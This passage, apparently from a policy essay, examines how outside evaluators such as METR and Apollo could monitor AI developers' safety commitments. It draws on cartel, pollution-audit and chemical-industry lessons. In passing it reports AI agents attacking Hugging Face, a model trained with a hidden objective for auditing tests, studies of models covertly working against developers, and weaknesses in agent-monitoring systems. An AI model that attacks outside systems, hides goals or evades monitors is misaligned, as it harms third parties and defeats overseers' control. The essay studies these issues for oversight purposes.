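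Two appeals courts have made a similar distinction in other cases about shared pricing software. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. The hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn* won, but in July 2026 another court revived a lawsuit against casino hotels that allegedly fed confidential pricing data into the same product.

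### Why a cartel might prefer to know less

These rules are based on the premise that firms collude more easily when they know more about one another. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky show that this is sometimes wrong. Information helps a cartel detect cheating, but it also helps a member choose the most profitable time and place to cheat.

A cartel can survive only because its members know less about each other's markets. Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's home markets, and each market is equally likely to be strong or weak in any month. Secretly invading a strong market earns the invader 12, and invading a weak one earns 2. The victim always notices because it loses sales, and the agreement then collapses, which costs the invader 9 in future profits. If the firms can see the state of each other's markets, each will invade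 when the other's is strong, because 12 is more than 9. If they can't, an invasion earns 7 on average, which is less than 9, so neither firm invades.

Some real cartels hid their members' figures from one another. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how the makers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed a calculator around the table so that each could add its own sales and see only the total. Each firm could then work out its own market share without learning anyone else's.

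The effect depends on the cartel being able to catch cheating without the extra information. The victim in the example can detect an invasion without help, but Stigler's sellers cannot see one another's secret discounts, so they gain more from pooling their records. Keeping rivals' secrets from one another is therefore still a sensible default for competition policy. But it does not prove that an agreement is innocent, since a cartel might choose the same arrangement for its own reasons.

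A pacing agreement could benefit in the same way. If a developer knew that its rival was about to finish a much stronger model, it might pick that moment to start a hidden training run. A monitor that told developers only whether everyone had kept to the limit would make cheating harder to time. It would also keep their plans confidential, so limiting what the monitor shares would help both the agreement and competition.

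### Sorting what AI developers know

Safety work requires rivals to share some information. If one developer discovers a way for AI agents to escape a test environment, the others need to know before it happens to them.

American competition authorities addressed a similar problem in April 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the agencies thought properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical material such as signs of an attack, malware signatures and defensive measures, which it contrasted with information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. By analogy, information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities looks fairly safe to share, but the analysis warns that discussions of capabilities,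 training investment, release timing and the pace of development carry more antitrust risk.

The table extrapolates this distinction to five kinds of information. The statement was written for cybersecurity and does not settle what AI developers may share.

| Information | Commercial sensitivity | Who could receive it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Usually low, unless they reveal customers or unreleased models | Other developers at once; the public soon afterwards |
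| Vulnerabilities | Usually low, although early publication helps attackers | Affected developers at once; the public after repair |
| Test results | Low for a released model, high for an unreleased one | The monitor before release; everyone at release |
| Compute plans | High | The monitor; others learn only whether a limit was kept |
| Release dates | Very high | The monitor, if it needs them; everyone when the developer announces them |

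Telling rivals privately is the safest way to share a vulnerability at first, though it is usually the riskiest way to share other information. Telling everyone immediately could cause the harm that the report is meant to prevent.

A single document may also contain several kinds of information. An account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would be useful to every developer if it explained how the safeguards failed. The other developers would not need to know how much computing power the test used or when OpenAI planned to release the model. A monitor can often separate safety information from commercial information, but not always. For example, the finding that an unreleased model can now carry out a cyberattack by itself is both a safety warning and news about a competitor's progress.

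### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR now has inside access to two direct competitors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees much as they would to colleagues working on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

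A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's evaluators may receive material including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of employee-level access, so METR may learn more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

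METR could carry two kinds of secrets between developers. One is know-how, such as a training method or the design of a monitoring system. The other is plans, such as how fast a company's models are improving or when the next one will be ready. METR's work on AI-assisted research at Anthropic involved both. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's published findings include an estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this progress. OpenAI would presumably like to read that analysis, because it could show whether Anthropic was likely to pull ahead.

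An evaluator could reveal a developer's secrets without handing over a document. If it had watched a method fail at Anthropic, it might advise OpenAI against trying it, and that advice would pass on the secret, much as RealPage's recommended rents allegedly passed on landlords' data. Even the fact that METR is testing a model can suggest that a release is near.

Leaks of know-how and leaks of plans affect competition differently. If know-how reaches a rival, the rival becomes stronger. That hurts the company that developed it and may weaken its incentive to invest, but it does not help the two companies collude. Knowledge of a rival's plans could help them collude. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic would release nothing for six months, it could delay its own model without losing customers. It might use the time for testing or simply cut spending.

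Developers have good reason to stop leaks of know-how, but less reason to stop an exchange of plans that helps them both. The safeguards they have discussed fit this pattern. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that the companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Customers, who would lose from an exchange of plans, are not part of these negotiations.

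Separate teams are the most direct safeguard. METR (2026) described some of its arrangements in February, before these embedded placements began. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename. METR warns staff not to reveal secrets through calendar entries and notes that even denying access to a model can give something away. It also flags bets on public prediction markets where it may have inside knowledge.

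These rules limit how many people know a secret, but METR's description includes no rule barring someone who has worked inside Anthropic from working inside OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that the companies were discussing a ban on evaluators working at two labs simultaneously. Since METR now has agreements with both, such a ban could apply only to individual employees, and no public document confirms that it does. It also would not cover a manager who supervises both teams or an employee who switches teams a month later. A stronger rule would give each team its own supervisor for sensitive findings and require a waiting period before anyone changed teams.

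During a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR's researcher was accompanied on site and used a company device that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These physical controls make it harder to copy files, but they don't stop a researcher from passing on what they remember. Hackers are also a concern, because a shared evaluator can hold several companies' secrets at once. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and probed its systems earlier in the year, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

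Aggregation is less promising. METR (2025) planned to combine its assessments of individual companies into public reports on the whole industry. The first, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Four companies are too few for an average to conceal each one's figure. Even the old American policy required five, and a developer that knows its own figure can estimate the others' from public information about their chips and data centres. An industry report can safely describe common weaknesses, but it should not publish an average of planned computing power.

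Delaying publication works better for plans than for dangers. A compute plan loses most of its value to rivals once the training run is over and the model is on sale, so a monitor could publish the details then. The delay would depend on that event rather than on a fixed number of months taken from the rental market. Disclosure of an urgent vulnerability cannot wait that long. METR has not documented any general waiting period for commercially sensitive findings.

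Publishing information removes the advantage of a private tip, because rivals learn it no earlier than customers do. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, so this safeguard is at least partly in place. But publishing a developer's future release date would still help developers coordinate. The evaluator should not share that kind of information with other developers, and should keep a record of its contacts with them that a competition authority could inspect.

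## Whether the monitor is independent and free to publish

Confidentiality rules that keep a developer's plans from its rivals can also keep unfavourable findings from the public. If the developer chooses the evaluator, decides what it may examine and approves its report, outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result.

### Capture and collusion

A firm can control its monitor by selecting it, paying it, setting its questions, deciding what it publishes, or dismissing it. Few monitors are free of all five kinds of control. For example, an evaluator may refuse a developer's money but still need the developer's permission to enter the building.

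A captured monitor serves the firm it is supposed to check, usually by overlooking or playing down that firm's wrongdoing, while a colluding monitor serves all the firms at the expense of people outside the agreement. If the lysine cartel's auditors had helped Ajinomoto hide its extra sales, the other producers would have lost money and farmers might have got cheaper feed. AC-Treuhand instead harmed people outside the cartel it served, by giving the producers figures they could all rely on.

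Cartels will pay for a monitor that favours no member, so a monitor's independence from each firm doesn't show that an agreement is protective. That independence may just make a cartel work better. People outside the agreement also need the monitor to be independent of the firms as a group.

| Power over the monitor | How one firm could use it to escape detection | How all the firms could use it against outsiders |
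|---|---|---|
| Selection | Pick a lenient auditor | Pick an auditor who will keep the agreement secret |
| Payment | Make next year's fee depend on a good report | Give the auditor a share of the extra profits |
| Questions | Steer the auditor away from weak points | Have the auditor check delays but not safeguards |
| Publication | Delete unfavourable findings | Circulate findings only among members |
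| Dismissal | Replace an auditor who finds a breach | Replace an auditor who goes to the authorities |

A cartel would find it hardest to give up control of publication, because customers and prosecutors could read the monitor's findings. But freedom to publish does little good if the monitor has studied the wrong thing, such as release dates instead of safeguards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

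The best evidence on capture comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

An auditor who could lose a client by reporting honestly has a reason to lie. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from the client and values next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's, so that the future of the relationship is worth 90. If an honest report would lose the client, and a false one has a one-in-five chance of exposure, the penalty for lying has to exceed 450 (five times 90) to keep the auditor honest. If somebody else assigns the auditors, an honest report doesn't lose them business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

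Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were allocated at random.
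2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, so they no longer depended on the plants for money.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

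Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the rest, or about a fifth of the ordinary spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The researchers measured emissions in their own survey, so this result does not depend on what the auditors wrote.

Some auditors worked in both systems at once and were more honest in the new one, which suggests that incentives made the difference rather than character or skill. This is encouraging for AI, where qualified evaluators are few and replacing them all would be impossible.

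The experiment cannot show which change caused the results, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The flat fee was also higher than the usual price of an audit, so some auditors may have been able to afford proper measurements for the first time. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups, and the roughly 30 plants in each would probably have been too few for a clear answer. The second year offers a partial comparison, since pay for accuracy only began then, but the auditors also had a year's experience of being checked. The study is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but not for central payment alone.

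Gujarat's audits also differ from AI evaluations in two important ways. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, whereas an AI evaluator's report may have no consequence beyond bad publicity. Soot also has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so a second team could repeat the measurement and get a comparable answer, while two AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

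The experiment also addressed only the capture of auditors. A cartel could adopt the same measures, choosing auditors by lot, paying them from a common fund and checking their work against invoices, and it would probably enforce its quotas better.

### Planting a breach to test the monitor

Back-checks work well when breaches are common, as they were in Gujarat. But if an agreement succeeds and everyone complies, a monitor can report "no breach" every month without checking and be right every time, so it has little reason to do the work.

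*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to do its job. The person in charge occasionally and secretly tells a worker to break the rules, and pays the monitor according to whether its report matches that instruction. Airports do something similar when an official carries a fake weapon through security to see whether the screeners notice.

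Suppose inspection costs the monitor 2 each month, and the organiser plants a breach in one month out of ten. If the fine for missing a planted breach is 30, a monitor that doesn't inspect expects to lose 3 a month, so inspecting is cheaper. Reporting a breach every month without inspecting doesn't help either, provided false alarms also carry a fine, because the monitor would be wrong nine times out of ten. Planting fewer breaches lets the agreement hold more of the time but requires a larger fine. With one planted breach in a hundred months, the fine must be at least 200.

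A back-check repeats a measurement of what a firm did. A planted breach has a right answer known from the start, so it also works for conduct that nobody can measure twice. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed, so the experiment tested the auditors' access as well as their ability.

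Evaluators already test developers' internal monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for spotting misbehaving agents. A pacing agreement could test its outside monitor too, by having a developer secretly run a small, harmless training job that should trigger a report. The developer must not warn the monitor, so someone else would have to design the test and keep a record of what the monitor should report.

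However, a planted breach shows whether the monitor looked, but doesn't show whether it is willing to embarrass the firm. A captured evaluator that could recognise the planted breaches might report all of them and stay silent about the real ones.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sets the questions

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. When Anthropic announced METR's placement on 15 October 2026, it also described three tiers of access, which Reuters summarised. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights to the second, and access like an employee's. METR was in the third tier, while the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in the first.

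OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of its four evaluators a different task. Apollo Research and Transluce are research groups that test AI models, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

| Developer and evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
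| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Anthropic's approval needed |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, records and staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model, logs and monitoring records from that run | After redaction |
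| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | After redaction |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. A developer has legitimate reasons to vet people who will handle its secrets, but it could also use this veto to keep out its most knowledgeable critics.

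Payment arrangements vary. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* page says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its announcement that month. OpenAI offers to pay its outside evaluators but does not make payment depend on the result, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

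Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture looks less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding none of its shares and taking none of its funding. Accenture seems not to meet the funding criterion.

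Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI. The public can't treat people who helped fix a model as independent judges of whether it is safe, even though their help during training may prevent more harm than a critical report afterwards.

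At OpenAI, METR can decide what to prioritise and which tests to run, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected and under agreed terms of access. If something alarming happens in a different run, METR may never see it. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

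These claims are important and specific enough to be proved wrong, which makes them better than a general invitation to look around for a few days. But an evaluator that can only test claims will miss any danger nobody thought to make a claim about. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed much wider terms. Under the proposal, Mother Jones reports, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than this.

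Apollo's time is limited as well. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, while Reuters mentions no end date for METR's placement at Anthropic. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often have too little access to models, too little information and too little time, any of which can make an evaluation less rigorous. A developer that is generous with one of these can therefore still leave the evaluator unable to do the job. Charnock and colleagues add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

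### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently changed.

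Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports, which matches its first tier. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

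The published terms are better than the reported demands of 5 October. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are closer to METR's than the criticism of OpenAI would suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

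An evaluator's right to contest a redaction stops the developer from presenting a censored report as complete. The missing fact stays hidden, but readers learn that something was removed and that the evaluator thinks it matters. If the same kind of gap appears in report after report, readers can reasonably start to suspect the developer.

The same information is often both a commercial secret and safety evidence. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits even to METR. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but excluding architecture, the basic design of a model, is harder to justify. A new design might, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, which would be both a valuable trade secret and one of the most important safety facts about the model.

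An evaluator may also hold back voluntarily to preserve its access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood investigated and stood by their findings. They said they had changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redacted non-public information. Reuters reports that they also said their drafting and redaction choices reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

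METR was similarly cautious in its industry-wide risk report of May 2026, where it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote acknowledged that companies could leave the exercise silently and that METR had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. The prospect of continued access can influence an unpaid evaluator in the same way that the prospect of next year's fee influenced an auditor in Gujarat. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

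However, a developer can receive a bad review and still invite the reviewer back. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is only one case, and the criticism concerned Anthropic's reasoning rather than any misconduct.

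### Conversations with staff, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Because a company decides what to write down, employees can tell evaluators things its documents leave out, such as which test the team skipped or which result everyone is worried about. METR's October proposal therefore asked for private interviews with staff. It also asked for timely publication and openness about limits on access.

Anthropic lets its employees share almost everything outside the excluded categories with METR. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is more restrictive. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee who isn't on the list therefore cannot speak to Apollo in confidence. Sydney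 Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

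There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because employees can misremember or hold grudges, and a published error would be unfair to the company. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important facts in writing, but they use this to supplement other evidence and would be alarmed if a client refused. Apollo's readers should treat a company's refusal to confirm the same way.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October, which made private conversations more sensitive. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called the stated reasons pretexts and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.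 Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, that their misconduct went beyond the alleged sharing, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

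Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets, or it may have applied a vague rule to people it found inconvenient. A colleague deciding whether to talk to an evaluator cannot tell which is true, and will probably say less. The three warned of this chilling effect in an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

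Developers could reduce this fear by stating in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it. Anthropic has partly done this with its short list of excluded subjects. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, endorsed protection from retaliation as one of the minimum conditions in the evaluators' public letter.

### Sam Altman's pledge

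On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". After the November announcement, Korbak said that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon an "awkward overpromise". Zvi was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators without being forced to, but he also thought the agreements fell short of the pledge.

OpenAI defends the agreements as a first phase. It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires an independent assessment but does not say what access the assessor should have.

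The critics are right about the wording, since an employee doesn't normally need approval to talk to colleagues and can read the company's messages. OpenAI may still be keeping its promise under the Accord, because the Accord asks for much less. The four-month term will help show whether this is a first phase. If Apollo's next agreement has the same restrictions, the lack of standards will be a less convincing explanation for them.

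### What each arrangement could establish

Even an honest evaluation supports only a narrow conclusion if its scope is narrow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four assurance levels to make this clear. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, and must trust much of what the company tells them. Higher levels add time, access and independent confirmation. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception by the company and be strong enough to support an international treaty.

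The developers have not assigned these levels to their agreements, so placing them takes judgement. SecureBio's review of one chapter and Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests look like level 1. Such reviews can find errors in a stated argument or gaps in a set of tests, but they cannot show that the company behaves safely in general. Goodfire's work is hard to place because it is mainly advice to the developer.

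Apollo and METR at OpenAI should be able to go somewhat beyond level 1. They will see training records and unreleased models, and could give reasonable assurance about those systems. They could not say much about models or runs that OpenAI left out. METR's placement at Anthropic is the most promising of the six because it covers the company's practices as well as selected models. If Anthropic said it had stopped a certain kind of training, METR could compare the claim with internal records and with what staff told it.

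Even so, METR at Anthropic is well short of level 4. Anthropic can withhold certain categories of information, and six people can examine only a fraction of what a large company does. The Hugging Face investigation shows both problems. It began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The investigators got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what OpenAI had supplied. Complete access would not have solved the second problem, because there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

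The assurance level a shared commitment needs depends on what the developers have promised. Level 1 may be enough for a promise to run a particular test before release, because the evaluator can repeat the test. A promise not to exceed a limit on computing power requires much more assurance, because the evaluator must be confident that there is no hidden run in the company or in data centres it rents. None of these six arrangements could establish that yet. A developer that slowed down because METR had found nothing at its rival would be relying on more assurance than METR had offered.

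## How deviations are corrected

Once a monitor finds a breach, someone has to make the developer correct it, by means that can range from a private conversation to a court order. Who decides on the correction, who is harmed by it and who gains from it can show more about whom an agreement serves than how harsh the correction is.

### From a private word to a court order

| Correction | Who decides | Who bears the cost | Who gains |
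|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The monitor | The developer, which has to fix the fault | People the fault endangered, if the developer acts |
| Publication | The monitor or a public authority | The developer, through lost trust and custom | Customers, investors and officials who can act on the news |
| Loss of certification | The certifier | The developer | Buyers who want a safe supplier, and rivals that keep their certificates |
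| Loss of insurance, or a higher premium | The insurer | The developer, and its victims if it carries on uninsured | The insurer and its other customers |
| Fine | An association under its rules, or a public authority | The developer's owners | Whoever receives the money |
| Legal action | A court, once an official or a victim sues | Usually the losing side | People the court's order protects, and victims who win damages |

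A private notice is quick, takes little effort, and suits honest mistakes. But outsiders can't tell whether a monitor that works privately is fixing problems or hiding them. Publishing the deviation removes that doubt, although it hurts the developer only if readers can act on it. A business customer can cancel its contract, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have been a customer.

Certificates and insurance give customers and insurers their own reasons to care whether a developer keeps its commitments. A hospital might refuse to buy from a developer that had lost its certificate, and an insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to read the monitor's report. Neither certificates nor insurance has much effect on a developer that can do without them. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any insurer would cover, and the premium won't reflect the uninsured damage.

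Fines and lawsuits have more force, but a private association can fine only companies that have agreed to its rules. A fine can also be evidence of an unlawful agreement, as it was when the Fashion Originators' Guild fined members for supplying boycotted shops.

### Who receives the money

Suppose a developer sells a model a month before it passes an agreed test. The early release takes $50 million of sales from its rivals. A criminal also uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the repairs cost $2 million.

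If the developer had to compensate its rivals for lost sales, as the lysine producers did, it would pay them $50 million and the hospital nothing. It would owe the same amount if it had passed the test and won those customers with a better model. This kind of compensation is a sign of collusion because it depends on how much business changed hands, and so discourages the developer from competing at all.

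Repairing the model and paying the hospital have a different effect, because what a developer owes depends on how much danger and damage it caused. A developer that takes customers from its rivals without hurting anyone owes nothing.

A $2 million bill won't deter a breach that brings in $50 million of sales, so the correction may also have to take away the developer's profit from the breach. A fine deters the developer equally well whoever receives it, so the money can go to the public treasury or a fund for victims. Paying it to rivals would give them a reason to make false accusations and to keep everyone's market share unchanged.

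A company can be both a rival and a victim. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), describes Hugging Face as a rival AI company. If OpenAI paid to repair the servers that its agents attacked, it would be compensating for damage, whereas paying Hugging Face for customers who had switched to OpenAI's products would compensate for losses from competition.

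### Responsible Care, with no sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if it fails. They argue that persuasion works better when the company knows harsher measures are available. The American chemical industry tried persuasion with very few harsher measures to back it up.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster hurt the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers' Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive.

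The practices set out what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could have met the requirement by using less office paper. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), add that antitrust law limits the penalties such an association can impose.

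King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each part of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

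Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

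The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully say they were polluting less. But after 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old rate. Anyone who looked only at members would have credited the programme with a trend that was stronger among non-members.

Because membership was voluntary, its effect on pollution is hard to isolate. Companies with the most stubborn pollution problems may have joined because they needed help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join,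 but would not directly reduce emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Researchers could then use changes in the Louisiana plant's emissions to estimate the effect of membership, provided the two plants didn't also share new ways of cutting pollution.

The sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

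Accidents may have been an exception. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. Companies may have followed the programme's advice on accidents out of self-interest, because an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, whereas much of the harm from ordinary emissions falls on the neighbours.

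### What outside certification added

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later made outside certification compulsory. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that, from 2005, accredited auditing firms inspected each member's headquarters and plants. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

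Two studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but the studies would probably have detected a large one.

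This suggests that the programme lacked more than outside auditors. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Certification may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 the law already covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

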